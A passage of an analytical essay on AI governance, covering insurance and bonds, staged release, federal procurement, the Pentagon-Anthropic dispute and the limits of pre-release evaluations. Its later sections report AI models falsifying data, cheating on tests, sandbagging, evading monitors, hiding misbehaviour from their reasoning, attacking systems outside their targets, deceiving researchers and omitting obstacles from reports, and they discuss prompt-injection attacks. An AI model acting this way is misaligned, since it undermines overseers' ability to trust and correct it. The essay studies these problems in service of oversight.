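A single insurer couldn't lose customers to a cheaper and less careful rival. It could also inspect all the leading companies, and each developer would have a reason to complain if another's recklessness raised everyone's premiums. But developers that own their regulator may be lenient with themselves, and a single insurer that misjudged a risk would misjudge it for the whole industry. Trout's employer could benefit if governments made developers buy insurance, although it didn't fund the article.

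Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a related proposal in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Governments would decide what results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI developers would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators, which could lose its licence for doing a bad job. This would bring competition and private expertise into regulation, as sureties do in construction. However, a private regulator that risks only its licence may have much less to lose than an insurer that must pay for damage, and it might attract customers by being lenient.

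### Who could pay for a catastrophe

BP paid more than $60 billion after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 and survived. A few AI developers could probably survive a similar cost. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024. A younger developer that depends on investors is in a weaker position, even if those investors value it at hundreds of billions of dollars. Most of that value depends on profits that investors expect later, and it could vanish in the week after a disaster, when victims were just starting to seek compensation.

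Nobody could pay for the worst cases. US government agencies often value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so the million deaths in Weil's example come to over $10 trillion, or about 100 times Alphabet's 2024 profits. No surety could back a bond that large either.

The threat of losing everything may still make a rich company careful, and Alphabet has far more to lose than a small Texas oil producer. But a developer that could lose at most $1 trillion would have a financial reason to accept ten times too much risk of a $10 trillion disaster.

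It would also be hard to decide when an AI developer should forfeit a bond. If forfeiture depended on whether a model had contributed to an epidemic, the parties might spend ten years in court.

A government could instead attach a bond to promises it can check. For example, a developer might forfeit $1 billion if it hid a test result or failed to cut off access within a day of a lawful order. The bond wouldn't compensate the victims of a catastrophe, but the developer could afford it, and a court could decide fairly quickly whether the developer had kept its word.

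## The case for staged release with a right to stop

Approval requires officials to judge how dangerous a model is before anyone uses it, and a bond requires them to guess how much money would cover the harm. Supporters of staged release prefer to delay both judgements until there is more evidence. The developer widens access only if the evidence from the first users is good enough. If it isn't, the developer or a regulator has a right to stop the release.

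Investors and government buyers have worked this way for decades, so there is far more evidence about them than about AI developers.

### Why buyers pay in steps

Suppose a city wants a traffic-control system that costs 100 and will be worth 200 if it works. The city can't tell whether the supplier is any good and puts the chance of success at 40%. If it pays the full price upfront, it loses 20 on average (0.4 × 200 − 100), so it should refuse those terms.

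Now suppose the city can pay 20 for a trial at one junction, which will show whether the full system would work, and then decide whether to spend the other 80. It goes ahead only in the 40% of cases where the trial succeeds. The project is now worth 0.4 × (200 − 80) − 20 = 28, and the most the city can lose falls from 100 to 20.

This works well only if the first step is cheap. If the trial cost 60 of the 100, the project would be worth only 4, because the city would have spent most of its money before learning anything.

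Venture capitalists, who invest in young companies, usually pay in rounds and can refuse to fund the next one. In *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, Paul Gompers (1995) studied a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies. Investors checked on companies more often in industries where companies had few tangible assets, spent heavily on research, and owed most of their market value to future growth. An investor in such a company has little to sell if it fails, and the founder has more room to spend the money on a pet project. Companies that went public had received more rounds than those that failed. This is consistent with investors cutting off funding to weak companies, although a company that survives longer also has more time to collect rounds.

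A frontier AI developer resembles the companies that investors watched most closely, which suggests that its stages should be short. But an investor can't lose more than he has put in, whereas releasing a model to 1,000 people limits the harm to the public only if harm grows with the number of users. That is roughly true of bad medical advice, but not of a model that can help design a pathogen, because one user might be enough. For the worst dangers, who gets the model first therefore matters more than how many people get it.

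### The temptation to dress up results

When investors fund a company in stages, the founder knows when they will next decide whether to continue. Francesca Cornelli and Oved Yosha (2003), in *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities*, use a mathematical model to show that this tempts her into "window dressing", making short-term results look better than the project's real prospects. For example, the founder of a software company might ship a half-finished product to reach a sales target and avoid losing the project, even if refunds will cost the company more the following year.

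Staging can lose its value if suppliers can rig the trial. In the city's case, a bad supplier might sometimes do this by secretly having staff adjust the lights by hand. If a quarter of the bad systems pass the trial, the project is worth 16 instead of 28. If three quarters pass, it is worth −8, and the city shouldn't start.

Cornelli and Yosha's remedy is a loan that the investor can convert into shares. An investor who sees excellent results will convert, because shares in a successful company are worth more than repayment of the loan. The founder then keeps a smaller part of the profits. Exaggerating her results makes her less likely to lose her funding but more likely to give up some of her company, and with the right terms she gains nothing by exaggerating.

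This is theory, but the temptation it describes seems just as strong in AI. A developer that wants to find out whether its model can help hackers will try hard to make it do so, but one that needs a low score to release the model next week has a reason to give up early. Without lying, it can use weaker prompts, give the model less time, or train it on problems that resemble the test, so that the score improves but the model is hardly any safer.

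A regulator could apply the principle behind the convertible loan by making developers pay for exaggerated results. Suppose a developer reports that its safeguards stop 99% of attacks. The regulator could allow a wider release in return for a bond, which the developer would forfeit if independent testers later measured 90%. A developer that doubted its own figure would then have a reason to report a lower one and wait. Regulators could also give more weight to evidence from the previous stage, because several weeks of records from real users are harder to embellish than a single test, especially if someone other than the developer collects them.

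### How NASA bought cargo flights

In 2006 NASA needed companies to carry cargo to the International Space Station once the Space Shuttle retired. It agreed to pay SpaceX up to $278 million and Rocketplane Kistler up to $207 million to develop and demonstrate new spacecraft. Neither company had yet put anything into orbit.

NASA divided the money into fixed payments for milestones, such as a design review, an engine test or a demonstration flight. The agreements set out in advance what the company had to show for each one. If a milestone cost more than expected, the company bore the extra cost, and if the company missed it, NASA paid nothing for it. Some milestones were financial, because NASA covered only part of the cost and each company had to raise the rest privately.

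Rocketplane Kistler completed its early milestones but couldn't raise enough private money. NASA warned the company in September 2007 and ended the agreement in October. By then NASA had paid about $32 million, and the agreement let it keep the remaining $175 million or so. It used that money to replace the company within four months, holding a new competition and choosing Orbital Sciences in February 2008 with an offer of $170 million.

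The programme worked. SpaceX's capsule reached the station in May 2012 and Orbital's in September 2013. NASA later estimated that it would have spent about $4 billion developing SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket in its traditional way, while SpaceX put its own cost at about $300 million. Much of this success was probably due to fixed prices and competition, so these results don't show what staging alone achieved.

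NASA wasn't always so strict. SpaceX reached the station nearly three years later than planned, and NASA added $118 million to each of the two surviving agreements for extra milestones. It also signed delivery contracts worth $3.5 billion with the two companies in December 2008, before either had flown the rocket it would use. With the Shuttle about to retire, NASA needed at least one of them to succeed, so cutting off a late supplier would have hurt NASA too.

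Stopping Rocketplane Kistler was easy by comparison, because anyone could check whether it had raised the money, no astronaut was relying on its deliveries, and NASA already had a second supplier at work. A regulator will find it easiest to stop an AI model under similar conditions. This is an argument for putting the hardest tests in the early stages, before hospitals and banks depend on the model.

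### Two ways to end a federal contract

NASA used a special kind of agreement instead of an ordinary federal contract. The US government can terminate an ordinary contract for default, because the supplier has failed, or for convenience, because it no longer wants the contract.

| | Default | Convenience |
|---|---|---|
| Reason needed | The supplier broke its promises | None, if the government acts in good faith |
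| What the government pays | Usually nothing for work it hasn't accepted | The work done so far, a reasonable profit on it, and the cost of winding down |
| What the supplier may owe | The extra cost of a replacement | Nothing |
| Main risk for the government | A long lawsuit | Paying for work it can't use |

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Selected Legal Tools for Maintaining Government Contractor Accountability*, the right to terminate for convenience is so well established that it applies even if the contract doesn't mention it. The same report notes that a default can lead the government not only to terminate the contract but also to bar the supplier from future ones.

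Suppliers have good reason to fight a termination for default. The Congressional Research Service's *Selected Legal Mechanisms Whereby the Government Can Hold Contractors Accountable* explains that they can argue the failure wasn't their fault, or that the government gave up its right to terminate by letting them carry on. If the supplier wins, the termination normally turns into one for convenience, and the government has to pay on those terms. In 1991 the Navy cancelled the A-12, a stealth aircraft that was late and over budget, and demanded more than $1 billion back from the two contractors. They went to court, and the case ended in 2014 with a settlement worth $400 million.

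A buyer who keeps accepting late work may weaken his right to stop. An AI regulator could likewise weaken its right to withdraw a model if it lets the developer miss several safety deadlines before trying to enforce one.

Brunjes, in *Designing For Success*, a doctoral dissertation, looked at which complex federal contracts end early:

- Contracts that the government awarded through competition were more likely to end early than contracts it awarded without competition.
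- Experienced contractors were much less likely to lose their contracts.
- Contracts that reimburse the supplier's costs were much more likely to end early than other types.
- Contracts under simplified rules, which leave more to the official's discretion, were less likely to end early.

Brunjes treats early termination as a sign of poor performance, and by that measure competition looks disappointing. A desperate firm that bids too low can win a competition and then fail, as Calveras and colleagues' theory predicts. But termination also requires a buyer who is willing to act, so a low termination rate could mean that suppliers are good or that buyers are stuck with poor ones. An official who has just turned down four other bidders knows where to find a replacement, while one who has used the same contractor for fifteen years may put up with work that he wouldn't accept from a newcomer.

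If a regulator can stop a release only for default, it must prove that the developer broke a rule, and it may need months to gather evidence about a model that is already doing harm. Stopping for convenience, which requires no proof of fault, is faster, but developers will reasonably ask who pays if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. One workable answer comes from federal procurement, where the buyer can stop first and then compensate the supplier for part of its loss. Ottaviani and Wickelgren also favor compensating firms after a reversal.

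### How the US government buys AI

A termination right is of little use if leaving the supplier is too difficult. In April 2025 the White House's budget office issued memorandum M-25-22 on how federal agencies should buy AI, much of which is about avoiding dependence on one supplier. The office tells agencies to secure terms that let them take their data and models elsewhere, ask for clear pricing, and get enough training and documentation to manage without the supplier. It also encourages them to pay for performance, monitor systems in use, and have suppliers give notice before adding new AI features.

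These terms are easy to get at the start, when several suppliers want the contract, and would be much harder to get a year later. The weakness is that an agency can own all its data and still struggle to leave, because its staff have learned how one model behaves and have built hundreds of prompts and small programs around it.

An executive order of July 2025 went further on who pays when an agency stops using a model. It requires federal contracts for large language models to include a commitment to "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". A supplier that breaks this commitment, doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time and loses the contract must pay the cost of removing its model. The payment clause is a good idea, but ideological neutrality is a poor trigger for it because people will disagree about whether a model is neutral. The clause could work better with a promise that is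 easier to check, such as reporting a serious security breach within two days.

In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for many federal agencies, proposed giving the government an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's AI for any lawful purpose. This would protect agencies from suppliers that want to withdraw their models or limit how agencies use them. It would also take away a developer's power to stop an agency from using its model in ways the developer considers dangerous. The proposal came just after the Pentagon and Anthropic had fallen out over whether a developer should have that power.

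### The Pentagon leaves Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon insisted on access for all lawful purposes. When talks failed in February 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

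M-25-22 doesn't cover national security systems, and the Pentagon had become very dependent on Claude. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called it a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model". Michael said the Pentagon had moved about 90% of the affected classified work to other suppliers by 10 September. Months earlier, it had moved its work on Maven, a system for analysing intelligence.

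The Pentagon planned to remove all Anthropic products by the end of August. It finished around the start of October because so many systems contained Claude, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), which cites the BBC. The removal took a little over seven months.

That is encouraging in one way, because it shows that a large organisation can replace a frontier model it uses for sensitive work. Michael also said that users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude, although he had an obvious interest in saying so. But few customers have the Pentagon's money or could get OpenAI, Google and xAI to compete for their business so quickly, so a regional hospital, for example, might need longer to switch.

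Seven months would be far too long if a model were doing serious harm. The Pentagon kept using Claude in classified systems for months after designating Anthropic a national security risk. Either it accepted a real danger because stopping immediately would have been worse, or the danger was less urgent than the designation implied.

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found one supply chain risk designation unlawful. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation retaliation, according to Kelley (2026), *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. She also accepted that the military should have wide latitude in choosing its suppliers, according to a CNN report quoted in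 CDR Salamander (2026), *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude to stop it from performing national security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Whatever Anthropic's intentions, a supplier that hosts a model or regularly updates its customers' copies does have the power to make such changes.

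Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Seventeen former officials from both parties backed the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", Vincent reported later that month. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to hear it.

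The Pentagon could probably have terminated its own contract for convenience with much less legal trouble. The designation went further by restricting what other companies could buy for their Pentagon work. Unusually for a safety dispute, the buyer left because the supplier wanted more restrictions. A government with broad power to stop AI models could use it against a developer for being too cautious or for criticising the government. Supporters of a right to stop therefore need to say what would justify using it and allow quick court review.

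### Staged rollouts of models

NASA wrote down what each company had to show and then decided whether the company had shown it. An AI developer that stages a release usually chooses the stages, collects the evidence and decides whether the evidence is good enough.

In February 2019 OpenAI published a small version of GPT-2, a model that writes text, and held back the larger ones because it feared people would use them for spam and disinformation. It published a bigger version in May, another in August, and the full model in November. In the meantime, several universities studied the larger versions. Researchers at Cornell found that people considered much of the text credible, and a group at Middlebury showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse, and built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text.

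OpenAI had promised to review its decision after six months, but it hadn't said what result would lead it to publish or withhold the full model. Its right to stop was also limited, because it could withhold the next version but couldn't recall the ones people had already downloaded. By August, two researchers had trained and published their own copy of the full-size model, which made withholding the original less useful.

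In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about a dozen large organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to around 40 others that build or maintain important software. They were to use it to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years.

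Besides testing the model, the first stage was meant to let defenders repair flaws, and each repair made later releases of similar models less dangerous. Anthropic wanted to offer models this capable more widely once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous outputs. This condition was sensible, but Anthropic didn't set a score that the safeguards had to reach, so outsiders couldn't tell when it had been met. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June and disabled it for all customers the same month, after a US government order. A government can reject the result of a staged release even when the developer has completed its own stages.

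OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 in June was different because the US government asked for access to be approved customer by customer, which puts someone other than the developer in charge of the stages. But approving customers doesn't test the model, so officials learn how it behaves only if those customers report back. It also doesn't settle what would justify opening the model to everyone, and officials may make a company they dislike wait longer than its rivals.

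Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 but at first kept it from the public over safety concerns, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The first users were trusted cyber defenders in Google's Fairwind Program. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Google planned to give these defenders and its own teams a version without the usual restrictions on hacking. Paying customers would get Argon next. The security company Wiz used Argon to scan public infrastructure, and Google said the model had found a critical flaw that earlier frontier models had missed, in software used by hospitals worldwide.

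Google said it was still adjusting Argon's safeguards in response to early testers and had also had internal and outside teams attack them. But according to Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, Google gave no date beyond "soon" and planned to widen access once it was convinced that the model was robust enough. On 13 October, after a restricted stage of 13 days, Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

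Thirteen days may have been enough to fix safeguards that were blocking harmless requests, but it was hardly enough for defenders to use the model to repair much of the world's software. A hospital that learned of a critical flaw on the first day might still have been testing the repair when Argon became available to everyone.

### How much a small stage can teach

Suppose 50 organisations each use a model 1,000 times and nothing goes seriously wrong. By a standard statistical rule, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious failures is below about 3 in 50,000. If the public then uses the model 100 million times a day, a rate within that limit could still mean up to about 6,000 serious failures a day.

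The first users also differ from the public. A developer chooses cyber defenders because it trusts them, so they won't show it how criminals would behave. They may also have a version without the safeguards that the public version will rely on. Their experience is good evidence of what the model can do, but weaker evidence of whether the safeguards will work. Hired attackers can provide some of the missing evidence, though thousands of members of the public will probably try things that no hired team thought of.

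More stages would help. A developer could release a system to 50 organisations, then to 5,000 paying customers, then to a few million people, and only then to everyone. Each stage would provide enough use to look for problems that were too rare to find in the one before. However, the extra stages would delay full release and make access unequal while they last. Large technology companies usually get access first, while a small business that maintains an important piece of software may have to wait, even though it needs the help more.

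Developers could borrow NASA's practice of fixing the test beforehand. For example, a developer might announce that it will move from 50 organisations to 5,000 customers if:

- 30 days pass without a confirmed case of serious misuse;
- an outside team fails to find a universal jailbreak in 500 hours of trying;
- the developer shows in a drill that it can cut off every user within an hour.

Anyone could then see whether the developer had kept to its own rule. A developer under pressure from a rival's launch would find it more embarrassing to skip a stage, and a regulator could require a bond to back the promise.

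A fixed test has the same drawback as the list of requirements in *Certified Safe*, because a model might meet all three conditions and still do something alarming that none of them covers. It therefore makes sense to require the developer to meet the conditions before widening access, but to let it pause for a reason that nobody foresaw. Regulators could have a similar power to pause a release for a few weeks while they investigate, and a court could end the pause if they can't justify it.

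## How far pre-release evaluations can be trusted

Someone has to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, even if the first stage of the release is small. Most of the evidence at that point comes from tests, and a perfect score still leaves a lot of uncertainty about how safe the model is.

### What a clean result rules out

If a model fails with probability p on each use, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, which is below 5% when p is more than about 3/n. Testers who see no failures can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the model might still fail once in 1,000 uses, or 1,000 times a day if people use it a million times a day. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million with the same confidence takes about 3 million trials without a failure.

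Small tests can miss rare behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task 10,000 times, and Astra falsified data in 17 of the runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, falsified data in 36 of 100 runs. If Apollo had also run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsified data.

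Repeating a scenario provides less evidence about a model's general behavior than testing the model in a new one. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by the security company Gray Swan that uses 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. That gap is too large to be due to luck, but the low figure covers only 25 scenarios, and a model that behaves well in all of them may behave badly in another.

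A low average failure rate is less comforting when somebody is trying to make the model fail. If a safeguard fails once in 1,000 attempts, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through. In OpenAI's tests, Astra had a 99.79% success rate in resisting instructions that an attacker had hidden in a web page or file. Gray Swan used its own collection of attacks, allowed 15 attempts at each scenario, and estimated that 8.5% of these attacks would succeed at least once.

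The 3/n rule also assumes that the test resembles real use. Suppose 1% of real requests are of a kind the testers never tried, and the model fails on half of them. It then fails on at least one request in 200, five times the limit 3,000 clean trials seemed to establish. Running more of the same trials wouldn't reveal this.

OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra, when stuck on a very hard hacking exercise, would attack systems outside its assigned target. At launch, OpenAI reported that Astra did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a different simulation, in which the model seemed to have internet access by accident and earlier attempts at the exercise had failed. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When AISI's instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, Astra did so in only 2 of 500 runs.

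Both sets of results could be accurate. OpenAI's test used only two planted targets, while AISI's gave the model an imitation internet. Six days after launch, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that the absence of failures in its tests didn't establish reliability in other settings. Readers of only the launch announcement could have formed a much better impression of the model.

### Abilities that testers miss

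A model may fail a hacking test because it can't hack, or because the testers gave it the wrong tools, too little time or a clumsy prompt. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a frontier model's abilities depend on its prompts, its tools and the other systems it works with, and that methods for anticipating misuse are immature. Testers also have much less time than the public. Apollo had three days with Astra, and could see the model's written reasoning at high volume on only two of them.

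Cheating by models is another obstacle. When METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. For example, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR measures ability by a "time horizon", the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half the time. Its estimate for Sol depended almost entirely on how it treated the cheating.

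| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the affected attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The first figure may be too low, because a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to solve the task honestly. METR didn't consider any of the figures robust. It still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI abilities. That was a reasonable judgement, but the test contributed little to it, and some of the evidence used instead came from the developer.

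Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and testers can mistake a refusal for inability. To avoid this in one set of hacking exercises, AISI switched off the filters that normally block such work. It also gave the models live internet access so that they could work more like human attackers. According to OpenAI, investigators later identified 19 events in which models had strayed outside the exercise, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another company's models. AISI says it exists to uncover this kind of behaviour before more capable models are widely available. But making a test realistic enough to reveal dangerous abilities can also make the test itself dangerous.

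A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform, the model could evade even monitors built to catch sandbagging. Sandbagging on instruction is different from sandbagging without being asked, but a low score from such a model is now weaker evidence that it lacks the ability being tested.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) noticed that scores on one group of biology tests had fallen slightly and worried that the models might be deliberately underperforming. Chance or a greater tendency to refuse could also explain a small drop, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

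### Tests that measure the wrong thing

Cheating can also make a model look more capable than it is. In AISI's hacking tests, a model has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of letters and numbers. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the web for solutions or attacking a system that wasn't the target. Finding the answer online doesn't show that a model can hack, while breaking into the testing software shows some hacking skill, though not the skill the testers meant to measure.

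AISI uses an AI monitor to look for cheating, and its staff review transcripts by hand before publishing scores. Asking the models didn't work well, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI once made a mistake in setting up an exercise that left it impossible to solve. The model being tested kept trying, and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems, which set off a security alert. AISI worries that pressure to test quickly will leave less time for this kind of checking.

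Good scores can also make testers less suspicious. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a set of tasks that tempt models to cheat. Its cheating rate was about zero on almost all of them, and the model seemed so honest that peralice at first assumed the few cases flagged by the automatic graders were grading errors. In fact, the model had described its own solutions falsely. In a separate task, it exploited a weak scoring system.

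Automatic graders raise false alarms as well. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which AISI had four models act as research assistants at an AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety research. An AI grader reported some sabotage, but people checked a sample of those cases and found that all of them were false alarms.

Evaluators can measure accurately and still disagree about what a test should measure. Vadlamani and colleagues describe a dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that a given score meant the same risk for both groups. Both sides used the same data but different definitions of fairness. Safety in AI has no agreed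 definition either, so two laboratories could test the same model properly and disagree about whether it is safe.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model with evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognizes when it is being tested, may behave differently in tests than it does after release. Its test results may therefore be a poor guide to its later behavior. Evaluators often look for this awareness by searching the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, for remarks about being in a test.

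Apollo found such remarks in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort. At Astra's maximum effort, the figure was 50.6%. Given those rates and the short testing period, Apollo believed, rightly it seems, that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour didn't provide substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, published in November 2026, reports that the model showed still more signs of evaluation awareness. It scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean developers are falling behind, because he expects the tests to become more misleading over time and the challenge to grow. The scores can't prove him right, but they give little reason to think the problem is getting easier.

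Counting how often a model says it is being tested misses any model that recognises a test without saying so. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 had. Sol may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them but said so less often.

Anthropic tries to get around this by examining a model's internal activity as well as its words. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results for Claude Mythos 5.2, where awareness of a test seemed to shape a real choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier Anthropic models. cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.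 The direction of the change matters because a model that suspects a test might become more careful, or more reckless because it thinks nothing is real.

peralice measured the effect directly by telling models, in one extra line of the prompt, that they were in a benchmark of agent behaviour. On one task, this cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold up more widely, a clean-looking test could understate how often a model cheats in ordinary use by a factor of about five.

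AISI's sabotage study had a milder version of the problem. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of the four models sabotaged anything, but Souly and colleagues accept that a model might do so only when it was very confident of getting away with it.

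Good behaviour in evaluations is hard to interpret. In June 2026, METR took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught it and the company had shared the findings. METR added that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

GPT-6 Astra came out a little over two months later. It misbehaved much less in OpenAI's tests, but when it did misbehave, its chain of thought was less likely to reveal it. Better training probably explains much of the improvement, and OpenAI built several of the tests after training finished, so the model couldn't have trained on them. But a model that had become better at hiding its faults might produce similar results, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't rule that out.

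### A model's ceiling and floor

Even a model that always tries its best can be inconsistent, and a small change in its instructions can make a big difference. OpenAI gave models tasks in realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions that made mistakes likely. GPT-5.6 Sol did something the user hadn't wanted, such as making an unauthorised transaction or leaking data, in 18.8% of cases, and in 8.0% when it had a written policy on when to stop and ask for approval. Astra occasionally falsified data in Apollo's test, but never did so over 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do.

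Testers can look for a model's ceiling (what it can do at its best) or its floor (what it does reliably). One of OpenAI's jailbreak tests measures the floor, because a model passes only if it resists all of an attacker's attempts. Small differences in reliability matter a lot in long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time has only a 36% chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake.

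Safety testers need to know a system's best and worst performance, and an average score can hide both. For a dangerous ability, they need the best, because an attacker can discard 99 failures and use the one success. For a safeguard, or a model's adherence to its instructions, they need the worst. In AISI's simulation, for example, stating one rule more clearly cut Astra's rate of outside attacks from 12% to 0.4%, but many users will forget to state the rule.

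### The model that OpenAI didn't release

Pre-release tests can go wrong in many ways, but they can still affect whether a model is released. The best recent evidence is GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October 2026 in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). On 28 September the company confirmed that it had shelved the model.

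OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the model reportedly ignored instructions and tried to deceive OpenAI's own researchers.

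These faults would have mattered a lot in this model, because its main attraction was its ability to do more work without human help. By withholding it, OpenAI also gave up what it had expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra. The loss was probably smaller than if OpenAI had withheld a first product, because customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, which had come out earlier that month.

Outsiders can't tell whether this was a false alarm. The public never used GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody can compare its test results with its behavior after release. Alignment tests often put a model under unusual temptation, so a high rate of deception in them doesn't show how often the model would deceive in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness could also have made the model look worse than it was. OpenAI notes that a model may behave carelessly because it mistakenly believes it is in a toy environment.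 To judge the decision, outsiders would need at least the tests, the failure rates and the pass mark, along with the same figures for the models that OpenAI did release.

Seven weeks later, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which it did release to the public. The model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI may have fixed most of GPT-6.1's problems.

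A developer that fails a test and tries again may eventually pass by chance. Suppose a test wrongly passes one deceptive model in five, and a developer submits five versions without fixing the underlying fault. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 67%. There is no evidence that this happened with GPT-6.2, but a regulator should ask how many versions failed before one passed.

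Using outside testers doesn't fully resolve doubts about pre-release evaluations. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information.

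### Tests built from real use

Developers can make tests closer to real use by building them from tasks people have actually given a model. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex. It kept each conversation up to the last turn, then had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new last turn. Another AI model simulated the tools, so a mistake couldn't delete anyone's real files.

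A monitor then graded each ending for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means behaviour a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without permission. Astra received 34 flags at that level, compared with 73 for Sol. Neither received a flag at severity 4, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the 3/n rule, that puts the rate of severity 4 flags on tasks like these below about 1 in 18,000.

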